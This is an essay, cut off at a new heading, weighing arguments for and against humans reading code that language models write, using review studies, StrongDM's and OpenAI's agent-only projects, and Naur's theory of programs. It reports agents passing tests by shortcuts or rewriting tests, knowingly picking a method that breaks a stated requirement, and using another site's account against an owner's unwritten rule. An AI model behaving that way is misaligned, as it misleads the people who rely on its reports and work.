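# Whether Humans Still Need to Read Code Written by Language Models

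## What reading code has been for, and how much now goes unread

Source code is human-readable text, in a programming language such as Python or Java, that a computer turns into a running program. Programmers have long read each other's source code before releasing it. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) traces the formal practice to 1976, when Fagan published a method of inspection at IBM. A group met and went through a program line by line. A lighter form has since replaced those meetings, in which a colleague reads the change on a screen at a convenient time and leaves comments. *Code Reviewing in the Trenches* (2019) reports that almost all teams at Microsoft required this kind of review before new code could be added.

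Language models now write a large and growing share of new code, and some teams ship it without anyone reading it. Whether that is sensible depends on why people read code in the first place.

### One small change, with and without an agent

Suppose an online shop gets complaints that its discount codes stop working a day early. A developer finds the line of source code that compares today's date with the expiry date and sees that it accepts a discount only before the expiry date, when it should also accept it on that date. The developer fixes this by adding one character, changing `<` to `<=`, and also writes a test, a small program that runs the main one and checks the result. The test uses a discount that expires on 31 May and passes only if the shop accepts it on 31 May and refuses it on 1 June.

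Next the developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the team's shared code. The old tests and the new one run automatically. A colleague then does a code review, reading the change in a diff, a display that shows the old and new lines side by side. Here the colleague might ask which time zone the midnight deadline uses. The shop's server is set to London time, so for customers in California the discount will still end at four in the afternoon. The tests pass anyway, because nobody thought to write one for time zones. The developer amends the change, the colleague approves it, and the developer merges it into the shared code. Customers get it in the next release.

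Small changes take little time to read. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed about nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the whole review took under four hours. Most of that was presumably waiting, since developers spent about three hours a week reviewing.

A developer can instead give the same complaint to a coding agent, which Monperrus describes as a language model in a loop that reads files, writes code, runs commands and tests, and takes in the output until it reaches the goal or some stopping condition. The developer pastes in the complaint and a few minutes later has a repair, a test and a written description of both. The developer never had to find the faulty line, so there may be no person who has understood it by the time the review begins. The model also wrote both the repair and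 the test, so if the repair treats "midnight" as midnight in London, the test very likely does too.

Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to work because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior ones could write it. Agents now write code faster than senior engineers can read it. Reviewers also learn a colleague's weak spots over the years, but a language model's competence is uneven and partly random, as *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out, so reviewers learn less from its past changes about where to look in the next one. Many teams have responded by having agents review the code as well.

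### The jobs that reading has done

Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, and 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, more than chose any other reason. But of the 570 comments they sorted from real reviews, only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors such as a wrong condition. Twice as many comments asked for tidier or more readable code. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues surveyed 44 developers about a recent change, and 2 said that the review comments had found a bug.

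Review may do more against defects than counts of comments suggest. One comment about a security hole can be worth a hundred about variable names, and developers who expect a reader may write more carefully in the first place, which a count of comments doesn't measure. Still, these figures predate coding agents, and they are a reason not to compare today's practice with an imagined past in which human readers caught everything.

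A second job is to check that the change does what somebody wanted. The question about midnight is an example, because the code did what its author meant, but the author had meant the wrong thing or had not thought about it. In the Microsoft interviews, understanding the change was the difficulty that came up most clearly, and one senior developer said the hardest thing was "understanding the reason of the change". Programmers also told Bacchelli and Bird that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. This suggests that the two jobs depend on each other, since a reader who does not know what the code is for will mostly catch typing errors.

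Reading also spreads knowledge through a team, which was close to the original purpose of code review at Google. Sadowski and colleagues interviewed the early employee who introduced review there. That employee mainly wanted developers to write code that other developers could understand, and also hoped that more than one person would know each piece of it, with finding bugs a secondary benefit. Google's records partly support this account. Developers had seen clearly more files than they had edited, because they had reviewed the rest, and those in their first year received more than twice as many comments per change as those who had stayed longer. The file counts don't show whether the newcomers remembered what they read.

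The remaining purpose of reading code, accountability, is harder to measure. When the discount code fails again, somebody has to answer for it to the customers and perhaps to a court, and having read the code gives that person grounds for saying "I checked this and believed it was right". Engineers in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) described accountability as shared by the team when colleagues reviewed the code, but it fell back on the individual when a language model was the reviewer. Reviewers of AI-written pull requests try to make up for this by assessing the person who submits the change. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 56 responses (28.7%) described shifting attention from the model to that person, asking whether they understand the change and will maintain it. Even Monperrus, who wants agents to replace human review for most changes, keeps human approval where the law requires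 a named person to be held responsible.

Monperrus takes four goals of code review from the older research: finding defects, checking style, sharing knowledge and maintaining team awareness. The list omits accountability and checking code against its intent. This matters for his case, because showing that agents can serve the four listed goals does not show that they can serve the other two.

### Vibe coding, and what became of it

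On 2 February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted about a way of programming he called vibe coding, in which the programmer tells a model what to build and tries to "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy accepted every change the model proposed, no longer read the diffs, and pasted error messages back in without comment until the errors went away. The term now covers any software development done by prompting a model and judging the result by how it behaves. Collins English Dictionary made it the word of the year.

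Karpathy had recommended vibe coding for throwaway weekend projects. On 4 February 2026 he returned to the subject under a different name, "agentic engineering". *Vibe Coding vs Agentic Engineering* (2026) reproduces his remark that programmers now do not write the code directly 99% of the time. He wrote that working through agents was becoming a default for professionals, though "with more oversight and scrutiny", as quoted in Definable's engineering journal. Professionals who had agents write their code were still supposed to pay attention to it.

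Software engineers differ in how closely they read the code their agents write. Valentina Servile's *Should we still design code for humans?* (Thoughtworks, 2026) describes a meeting of software engineers in Switzerland in mid-2026, where some participants checked their agents' output line by line. Others cared little about the code and preferred to spend their time on written specifications and automatic checks. A few companies go further and run software factories, in which agents write, check and merge the code and no person reads it.

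### How much goes unread

Code that a model wrote, code that a team merged without human review, and code that nobody understands are different things, though they are easy to confuse. People may closely review a change written by a model, and a programmer may merge their own change without anyone else reading it. A team may also approve every line of a system that none of its members can explain, or inherit one from colleagues who have all left. This lack of understanding is now called comprehension debt, and it can build up whether or not anyone approved the code.

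According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Two news articles about that document give different figures in their headlines. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* uses the measured share of lines merged into production. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* uses a public estimate by the company's leaders, which includes scripts and experiments.

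Neither number measures how much of this code went unread. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work. An automated Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change before it can merge. Human review has become a bottleneck, so engineers have almost certainly not stopped doing it. Anthropic is also not a typical company, because it builds and sells the tool and its staff get new models early. When LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 400 engineers for a 2026 report on software releases, most teams were using AI for a quarter of their code or less.

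The best public evidence on unreviewed code comes from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked agents' pull requests there over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the ag pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as it had been for humans' pull requests throughout. This suggests that projects were at first willing to merge agents' work without review, but later applied their ordinary review habits to it.

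This is only partly reassuring, because much depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had assigned the agent the work. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. If that developer counts as an independent reader, agents' code gets more independent review than human code, but if the developer counts as the author, it gets less. Agarwal and colleagues say they cannot determine from their data which interpretation is right. GitHub's records also don't cover private companies, and they track comments and approvals, which are not the same as reading.

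Other measurements, by contrast, suggest that code is getting less review. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani cites industry data showing a 31.3% rise in the number of pull requests merged without review, but doesn't give the starting level. Osmani also warns that the firms behind such figures sell into this market. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews by 228 developers in projects with no active agents changed in the same way, so something broader than the agents in a given project seems to be making reviews less thorough.

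On understanding, the most recent figures come from a second LeadDev survey, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, which Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…*, reported in November 2026. CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, sponsored it, and a finding that human reviewers cannot cope is good for CodeRabbit's business. The results are these:

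| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| Developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging | 82% |
| They understand the intent of that code but not every detail | 58% |
| Their organisation relies on agents to review code that those agents wrote | 47% |
| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivering software | 45% |
| They are very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones | 26% |
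| They mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests | 11% |

As the 82% shows, most of these organisations have people and agents reviewing the same changes, so the headline figure of 47% does not mean that nearly half of teams no longer read their code. The 82% and the 26% together are more troubling, because they suggest that people read a great deal of code without fully understanding it. That inference needs care, since the 26% excludes people who are fairly confident, and the Microsoft interviews showed that reviewers struggled to understand changes long before any model wrote them. Another survey has been reported more misleadingly. *96% Engineers Don’t Fully Trust AI Output, Yet Only 48% Verify It* rests on the finding that 48% of engineers *always* check AI-assisted code before committing it, so the other 52% would include an engineer who checks nine times in ten.

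Kerner also reports survey answers about a change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automatic system merges. When asked who is accountable for how the change behaves, 48% of respondents named the person who requested it and 14% named the person who approved it. In the online shop, the requester is the developer who pasted in a complaint about discount codes and may never have seen the line with `<=` in it.

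This may be tolerable for the shop, because a wrong discount costs a few pounds, customers complain quickly, and a better test would settle what happens at midnight. If a hospital handled its dosing software the same way, someone would be answerable for a decision that no person had made. Tests might find the defects in either program, but they would not teach a new colleague how it works. The dispute over reading code is therefore about which of its purposes teams can achieve another way, and for which software.

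## The view that humans can stop reading code

People who want to stop reading code mostly agree that reading it used to be worthwhile. They argue that other checks can now do most of what reading did, and that people's time is now too valuable to spend on diffs. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) writes, "You should not be reading the code," arguing that human readers slow their agents down. Bronsdon makes an exception for critical infrastructure and for code where a mistake could threaten lives.

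In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) is less confident that humans can stop reading code. Martin reviewed code by hand for years and still writes that "It isn't safe to stop reading code", but has stopped anyway. According to Martin, programmers already accepted this risk in exchange for speed when they let agents write code.

### Judging software by what it does

Customers of the online shop never see its source code, only whether the discount works. On this view, source code is a stage between what somebody asked for and the program that runs, and people can ignore it much as they ignore the machine instructions that a compiler makes from it. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to a firm's systems, took the idea literally and published its coding agent, Attractor, without any code. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, found only three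 detailed specification files there, with instructions for users to give them to their own coding agents.

Martin describes how a programmer might work this way on a service that supplies live American football scores. The programmer starts by asking whether users can get the scores, whether the scores match what is happening on the field, whether answers come back within 200 milliseconds, and whether any passwords have leaked into the logs. Agents turn these questions into tests, which Martin doesn't read line by line either. Martin then uses the finished service as a customer would and tries to break it. Martin thinks the checks should not come from the same source as the code, so humans set the requirements and do this final testing.

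Holders of this view argue that a program nobody has read can still be repaired or extended, because a model can explain or change any part of it on request. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave some support for this at a conference in June 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* that, according to Cherny, new engineers on the team talk to Claude so much that they get fewer chances to meet their colleagues. Anthropic now encourages them to program in pairs. So the model does seem to answer newcomers' questions, though engineers seem to lose some of the contact with each other that review used to bring about.

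Cherny's other example was Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator, Jared Sumner, used Claude to rewrite it in a different programming language in six days, which Cherny said would have taken a human team about a year. If a team can replace all of its code in a week, the exact code in any one version matters less. But Lichtenberg points out that Sumner knows Bun better than anyone else. The example therefore supports letting agents rewrite code that somebody understands, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody needs to have understood the code in the first place.

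Martin also thinks that bugs "are a lot more OK than they used to be", since no person has to fix them. Human review never guaranteed a release without bugs, so teams had to decide how many rounds were worth paying for, and a round of review by models now costs very little. Martin suggests using several different models, since they are less likely to miss the same problems, and showing one only the diff, another the whole codebase and a third only the specification. Martin concedes that they can still all make the same mistake if the specification is wrong.

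This argument is persuasive for faults that show up quickly, before they do much damage. It is less persuasive for the leaked passwords in Martin's own example. An agent might repair the leak within minutes, but somebody else would still have the passwords.

### The argument from scarce attention

Some invented numbers illustrate the economic case for not reading code. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review, for a total of five hours of human time. If an agent writes the code, a person spends only 0.2 hours (12 minutes) describing the task. Reviewing the result for an hour brings the total to 1.2 hours, so the team completes changes about four times as fast as before (5 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 4.2). Without review, the total is 0.2 hours and the team is 25 times as fast (5 ÷ 0.2 = 25).

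Better agents cannot close this gap, because an hour of review would limit the gain to five-fold even if writing the code took no time. Skipping review is also more tempting now that it saves five-sixths of the work, up from a fifth before the agent.

The 25-fold gain is too generous, though, because somebody has to prepare the checks that replace the reader. If that takes 0.3 hours per change, the total rises to half an hour and the gain falls to tenfold. Skipping review also lets through faults that a reader would have caught. Suppose there is one extra fault in every 50 changes. Over those changes the team has saved 50 hours of reading and spent 15 preparing checks, so it still saves time if the fault takes less than 35 hours to find, repair and apologise for. A wrong discount would almost certainly take less. A fault in a hospital's dosing software could harm patients, and programmers'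 hours don't measure that harm.

Teams at the companies that make coding agents reason this way. In *Harness engineering*, an account of a project at OpenAI, Lopopolo (2026) calls human time and attention "our one truly scarce resource". In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a post written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, Wang (2026) says the team aims for the minimum human review time "that doesn't raise reverts or incidents". A revert undoes a change already merged. This aim is attractive because a team can test it by cutting review a little and watching both numbers. However, the numbers count only faults that somebody has noticed, and they would stay flat even as the engineers understood their own software less.

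Removing one constraint also tends to expose another. According to Cherny, once Claude was reviewing Anthropic's pull requests as well as writing them, the difficulty shifted to maintenance and security. Cherny said these automated reviewers catch "pretty much every bug", although a human still approves each change. Lichtenberg thought that claim depended heavily on the words "pretty much". Martin expects the next bottleneck to be keeping the requirements accurate, and admits to not having fully solved that problem. The 25-fold gain is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast.

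### StrongDM's software factory

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person AI team that StrongDM set up in July 2025, with a charter under which people were to keep their hands off the code. McCarthy, who co-founded the company and the team, states two rules, that people must not write code and must not review it. A version of Claude released in October 2024 convinced the team. With earlier models, mistakes piled up over a long task until the program collapsed, but McCarthy says that long tasks began to "compound correctness" with this one.

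The team supplies a specification and a set of scenarios that each describe a user's attempt to complete a task from beginning to end. A scenario for software like StrongDM's might describe a new employee who asks for access to a shared folder, receives it, and loses it on leaving the company. Agents write the program and run it through the scenarios, then revise and rerun it until the results are good enough.

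The scenarios are often stored outside the codebase. The team had found ordinary tests unreliable because agents sometimes passed them by taking shortcuts, and an agent can also rewrite a test stored next to its code. Willison compares these held-out scenarios to hiring an outside team of testers, which is an expensive but very effective way to find faults.

A model judges the runs, and the team combines its verdicts into a score called "satisfaction", the fraction of observed runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. If the team ran 200 scenarios five times each and the model approved 970 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction would be 97%. The team preferred this to a plain pass or fail because much of its software contains language models and so doesn't behave identically every time.

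A single score does not show how serious the failures are. In this invented example, satisfaction is 97% whether the 30 failed runs are scattered over trivial faults or all come from six scenarios in which a departing employee should lose access. The program may be fit to release in the first case, but it certainly is not in the second. McCarthy does not say what score the team requires, or how often the judging model agrees with real users.

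StrongDM's program also has to work with services that other companies run, such as Slack for messages and Okta for logins. Running thousands of trials an hour against the real services would exceed their limits and might look like an attack, so the team had agents build replicas of six such services. According to Willison, the agents worked from each service's public documentation, and the team aimed for replicas that worked perfectly with the most popular software libraries written for the real service. Simulated employees in the Slack replica then asked for access to things. The solution is clever, and few companies could have afforded it when people wrote all the code. However, the replicas may miss behaviour that neither the documentation nor the libraries reveal, so a program could pass every scenario and still fail with the real services.

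Willison comes closest to being an independent witness. StrongDM invited him to visit with a small group in October 2025, and he saw working replicas and simulated testers only three months into the team's work. He was struck that the team was building security software, which he called the last thing he would expect anyone to make from unreviewed code. But a demonstration doesn't show how well the software performs in regular use, and McCarthy gives no defect rates or comparison with software built another way.

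McCarthy says that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models has room to improve. Willison calculated that this comes to about $20,000 per engineer per month and wrote that the method would be far less interesting to him at that price. The factory saves human attention partly by spending heavily on AI models, and the calculation in the previous section did not include that cost.

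On 5 March, a month after McCarthy's post, Ordman (2026) announced in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* that the security company Delinea had completed its purchase of StrongDM. The companies had agreed the deal before the post appeared. Delinea's *Why We're Acquiring StrongDM* (2026), published that January, explains that the company wanted technology for controlling access, including by AI agents, in places where older tools don't fit. Most of that technology presumably predates the three-person team, so the sale is weak evidence either way about the factory.

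### OpenAI's product with no handwritten code

In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI began a new internal product under the rule that people would write none of it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the program along with its tests, documentation and internal tools. Over five months, three engineers, later seven, used it to produce about a million lines through roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product by then. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built a handwritten version for comparison.

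The team did not forbid reading as StrongDM did. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and over time the team has passed nearly all of this work to agents. A typical change goes like this:

1. An engineer describes a task in ordinary language.
2. Codex starts its own private copy of the application, operates it through a web browser and reads its logs. If the task is to repair a bug, Codex first makes the bug happen and can record a video of it.
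3. Codex writes the change, tries it out in the running application and opens a pull request.
4. It reviews its own work, asks other agents to review it too, and revises until all of them are satisfied.
5. Often Codex then merges the change itself. It calls in a person only when the decision needs human judgement.

Reading probably became optional because there was too much to read. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is an average of about 670 lines each, whereas Sadowski and colleagues found a median of 24 at Google. An average and a median aren't directly comparable, and the million lines include documentation. But Lopopolo's engineers each merged about 3.5 pull requests per day, so an engineer who read all of their own would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day.

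The team relies heavily on rules that a machine can enforce instead of on human readers. Each area of the product has a fixed series of layers, from basic data types to the screens that users see, and code in one layer may depend on other layers only in a set direction. Programs called linters scan every change and reject any that breaks this order. Other rules limit file sizes or set how things are named. The team wrote the error messages for the agents, so each one explains how to fix the problem. Lopopolo says that a company would normally postpone such strict rules until it had hundreds of engineers, but that agents need them from the start.

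The team also lets changes through with few obstacles, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo adds that this would be irresponsible for a team that produced changes more slowly. It probably helps that most of the users worked for the same company, so they could complain directly to the engineers and the public was largely unaffected when the product had problems.

Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, makes the most useful criticism of the project in *Harness Engineering*. Böckeler observes that the measures Lopopolo describes keep the code orderly, but finds no account of how the team verified that the product did what it should. This is slightly harsh, since Codex does try its changes in the running application. However, the agent is then checking its own work, and Lopopolo doesn't say how often those checks were right. Böckeler also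 notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.

Lopopolo acknowledges that the team does not know how the structure of a program written entirely by agents will hold up over years, and that it had already needed regular cleanups to stop agents from copying bad patterns. Lopopolo also warns that Codex's ability to work independently depends on the tools built for this project and may not carry over to a team that hasn't made a similar investment. Böckeler doubts that fitting such tools to older, untidier software would always be worth the effort.

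Cherny advises companies that ask whether coding agents are worth the money to run a "shootout", giving Claude Code to only one of two teams and then comparing their speed, security and polish. A similar trial could test whether people need to read the code, with two teams using the same agents and only one reading what they write. Neither McCarthy nor Lopopolo reports such a trial. Each describes several months of work by their own team. Their accounts show that a small, skilled group can build a working product without routine human review, which many programmers would have doubted in 2024. They don't show whether either product has more faults than it would have had if people had read the code.

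### Cherny's steps of automation

On 17 July 2026 Cherny published a set of steps that he had seen engineering teams go through as they adopted AI. rentierdigital.xyz's *What Is Your AI Maturity Level?* paraphrases them roughly as follows:

| Step | Name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gated | Keeps AI away from anything that matters |
| 1 | Assisted | Works beside one agent and makes every decision |
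| 2 | Parallel | Runs 5 to 10 agents at once, each on its own copy of the code |
| 3 | Supervised autonomy | Handles exceptions, while agents review each other's work and routine changes merge automatically |
| 4 | AI-native | Sets the aims for 1,000 or more agents and looks at outcomes instead of diffs |

Each step is supposed to give agents more freedom and add stronger safeguards. Cherny's team seems to have followed a similar path. Cat Wu, who also works on Claude Code, read every permission request "extremely carefully" when the product came out in February 2025 and has delegated more with each new model since, according to an interview Wu gave Willison.

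When something goes wrong at step 1, a team naturally asks whether anyone read the code. At step 4 nobody has, so the team asks what the model needed to know but hadn't been told. Lopopolo's engineers already do this. When Codex fails, they ask "what capability is missing" and have Codex add it, rather than repairing the code themselves.

The same blog post gives an example of missing context. The owner of several websites needed to keep them completely separate, but had never written this down because it seemed too obvious. An agent found a more efficient way to do a task by going through a different site's account, which broke the separation. The blogger argues that any code reviewer would have approved the change, and that the remedy is to write such rules where the agent can find them. A reviewer who didn't know the rule would have approved it, but the owner might well have spotted the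 wrong account at once in the same diff. People often discover their unwritten rules by seeing something break them, and reading the code is one way to do that before release.

Dan Shapiro had proposed a similar scale in January 2026, which Willison (2026) summarised. At a middle level, the human is a full-time code reviewer, and at the top level, a "dark factory", no human looks at the code. On both scales, teams eventually stop reading code, but putting the stages in order doesn't settle the dispute over whether they can. Anthropic still had a person approve every change a month before Cherny published his steps.

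### A parser that its author does not read

Aaron Stannard's *Software 2.0* makes a narrower case than the others and in some ways a more convincing one. It describes a parser, a program that works out the structure of text, in this case the commands that an AI assistant called Netclaw tries to run on a user's computer. If the user has already approved `git pull`, which fetches the latest version of some code, Netclaw can run it again without further approval, provided the parser recognises it. A mistake by the parser can therefore let Netclaw run a command that the user never approved. Netclaw has thousands of active installations, and Stannard rarely reviews any of the parser's code.

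Stannard spends the time on specifications and on collecting commands from Netclaw's logs, each paired with the structure the parser should find in it. Codex then works on the code by itself, once for about two and a half days. The parser processes thousands of these commands in under a minute, and the whole collection runs again after each change. Stannard also tries early versions of the parser inside Netclaw and adds the commands they handle wrongly to the collection. New versions sometimes break things that used to work, but a day or two of use usually reveals this.

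Stannard thinks three features make this possible. The task is narrow, since the parser only describes a command's structure and does not determine whether the command is safe, and it stops with a warning when a command is too complicated. Checking takes little effort. Stannard learns about faults quickly, because Stannard also runs the main program that uses the parser.

For some software, the realistic alternative to unread code may be no software, or a review by somebody who can't tell whether the code is right. Stannard's parser is a clearer example of this than the larger projects. Stannard doesn't know every detail of the two command languages involved, doesn't want to learn them, and says that reviewing the code would add "approximately zero value". Without agents, the parser would not exist.

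Most of the original collection consists of commands that AI models had run in ordinary use, so it is a good guide to ordinary use but a weaker guide to attacks. An attacker trying to get a command past the approval system would look for one that the collection lacks. Users will complain if Netclaw keeps asking about commands they have already approved, but they may never find out about one that it wrongly ran without asking. Stannard looks for both kinds of error and accepts that no collection could cover every possible command.

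Stannard calls the parser a rare exception and does not extend the argument to most software, writing that "you should definitely be reading most LLM-authored code". Applications for ordinary users hold personal data and secrets and connect to many other systems, all of which takes a lot of work to verify. The online shop is one such application. Stannard's method would suit its rule for expiry dates, but not its payment pages or customer accounts. Once somebody had decided which time zone's midnight counts, a program could test the expiry rule for every day of the year in a second.

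## The view that humans must still read and understand code

Many programmers still think people should read most of the code that models write, with exceptions such as Stannard's parser. threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* gives a common reason. It describes a feature that looked simple but ended up as 50,000 lines of generated code. The feature seemed to work, which would have been enough for a side project, but customers depended on the software, and the author thought the risk of an outage was too great to leave the code unread. The author still often doesn't review code that only controls how a screen looks.

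Better models would gradually remove the worry about faults, but several other arguments for reading code do not depend on how many faults there are. Somebody who rejects one of these arguments may still accept another.

### Naur's theory of the program

The oldest argument comes from the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*. Naur held that programmers mainly produce their own understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the program text is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

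In Naur's main example, group A had written a good compiler for a programming language. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly larger version of the language, on a different computer, and decided to build on group A's work. Group B received the whole program with notes, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. When group B proposed ways of adding the new features, group A found that several of the most important proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had, even though the documentation discussed them at length. Group B had instead planned patches that would have wrecked the design. Group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

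Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without any help from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that many kinds of additions had made it useless.

According to Naur, programmers who have the theory can do three things that documents can't fully teach: say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, explain why it is the way it is, and see how best to change the program when the world changes. Changing it well means noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and Naur thought nobody could reduce this sense of resemblance to rules, any more than they could for faces or the taste of wine. Suppose the online shop starts selling gift vouchers with an expiry date. Somebody has to see whether a voucher is like a discount code, which the shop gives away, or like money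 the customer has already paid, and the line with `<=` in it doesn't show which.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running for years, and this becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. Naur considered it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone, and thought a new team would usually do better to rewrite the program from scratch. On this account, a program written by agents is dead from its first release if nobody ever understands it.

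However, the compiler story does not quite show that people should read code. Group B had the code and the documentation but still misunderstood the design. Talking to group A helped. So Naur is asking for people who work on a program long enough to know it well, which is more than a code review usually provides.

An obvious reply is that a model can rebuild the theory whenever somebody needs it. Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, accepts most of Naur's argument but points out that agents' logs are full of theory-building. An agent guesses how a system works, tests the guess and revises it, and when Goedecke races agents to find a bug, they sometimes win. *Naur vs LLMs* calls this theory-building an illusion, because a model learns from the written results of other people's work and never does the work itself. Whether it is an illusion hardly matters to the owner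 of the shop, as long as the model's explanations are right and its changes fit the program.

Goedecke's *In defense of not understanding your codebase* also says that Naur was wrong about revival. Engineers at large companies often take over systems that nobody still there understands, and Goedecke has done so by following one path through the program from end to end and branching out from there. Hartikainen's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) answers that this builds a new theory and doesn't recover the old one. Both may be right, since a new theory can be good enough for making changes even if the first team's reasons are permanently lost.

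Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, reverses Naur's argument. Agents remember nothing between sessions, so the theory has to be recorded outside them, and Monperrus thinks it belongs mainly in the code, because a machine can check what is there. Monperrus concedes that a computer cannot execute goals or the reasons for a choice. Programmers can put these in comments, but no test fails when a comment stops being true.

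*Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examined where developers recorded their reasons for 63 changes to five widely used open-source projects. The message attached to a change mostly gave its goal. The need behind the change and the alternatives developers had considered were more often in bug reports and pull requests, and other kinds of reason were scarce everywhere. For example, one message mentioned only that the project was dropping support for a certain network feature, while two bug reports described the crashes that the feature had caused. The researchers' tool, built on a language model, found 93.2% of the sentences that gave reasons, but almost half of the sentences it picked out should not have been included. It seems, then, that a model can find most of the reasons people wrote down, along with a good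 deal of irrelevant text, but cannot find reasons they only discussed in person.

Some rules are easy to miss even though they are in the code. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moved an old system to newer technology. It carried over the rules that were explicit in the code but missed some that depended on optional settings, including one that stopped users from deleting certain default codes.

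Better models will probably miss fewer of these. A model with lasting memory would also fix what Goedecke sees as the big weakness of today's agents, which is that they must rebuild their theory from scratch every time. Neither improvement would recover a reason nobody recorded, but a person reading the code couldn't either. This part of Naur's argument supports writing reasons down and keeping the people who remember them more than it supports reading diffs.

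### Decisions that the specification leaves open

Nobody can write a specification that covers every case, so whoever writes the code has to decide how to handle the rest. When an agent writes the code, the people responsible for the software may never learn what the agent decided unless they read it.

For example, the UT Austin course slides *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity* describe six agents, running on four different models, that each built a program to limit how heavily customers can use a service. Each customer has a balance of tokens that refills over time, and every request uses some tokens. The instructions did not specify what should happen if a request needed ten tokens when the balance could never exceed five. Five of the six programs rejected such a request but gave the customer a time to try again, although the request could never succeed. Five also accepted a request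 that used minus one token, and in four of those the customer's balance then rose above the maximum.

Martin conceded that using several different models as checkers has this weakness. The agents mostly went wrong in the same way, so a team comparing their programs would have found little disagreement to investigate.

A team could respond by writing a longer specification. The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) that this saves much less work than it seems to, because a specification precise enough to produce a working program reliably ends up very like code. Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program for managing coding agents, whose published specification contains lists of database fields, formulas and long passages of near-code. Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from this specification in the language Haskell.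 The resulting program had several bugs, and even once they were fixed, it made no progress on a task as simple as creating an empty folder for a new project's code.

This is a fair warning, but the specification was only a sixth as long as OpenAI's own version of the program, so it would have been much quicker to read if the attempt had worked. One failed attempt also does not show whether the specification left something out or the agent ignored part of it.

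Agents do ignore requirements. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, found that an agent sometimes considers a choice that meets a requirement and then settles for one that doesn't. In one task, a program had to repair the faulty fields in a record while preserving the good ones. The agent first planned to do this, then switched to a method that could overwrite good fields, which it described in its reasoning as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished program failed two of its 69 tests. Without those two tests, someone would have had to read the code or the agent's reasoning to discover the problem.

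Wang and Zhang then had agents report such choices before writing any code. They told the agent that its report would help the task's writers revise the task, so the agent could mention a choice without regarding it as a mistake. The agent then checked each choice against the original task. With one model, agents completed about 50% of tasks, up from about 44%. Asking the agent instead to look for mistakes in its plan made almost no difference.

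So a person can learn about at least some of these decisions without reading the code. UT Austin's slides similarly recommend that the agent list the unclear cases and a human choose what should happen in each. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a tool that keeps a permanent record of such decisions and links each to the code. This seems to me the most promising answer to the objection, since the owner of the shop can say which midnight counts without knowing how to program.

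It works only when the agent notices a decision to make, and agents are still poor at that. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), agents reviewed real software specifications and did worst at finding omissions, where they met only 22.8% of the criteria on average. Better models should improve on this and will more often guess correctly what people would have wanted, but they can't guess a policy that the people in charge haven't settled.

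### Mistakes that look right

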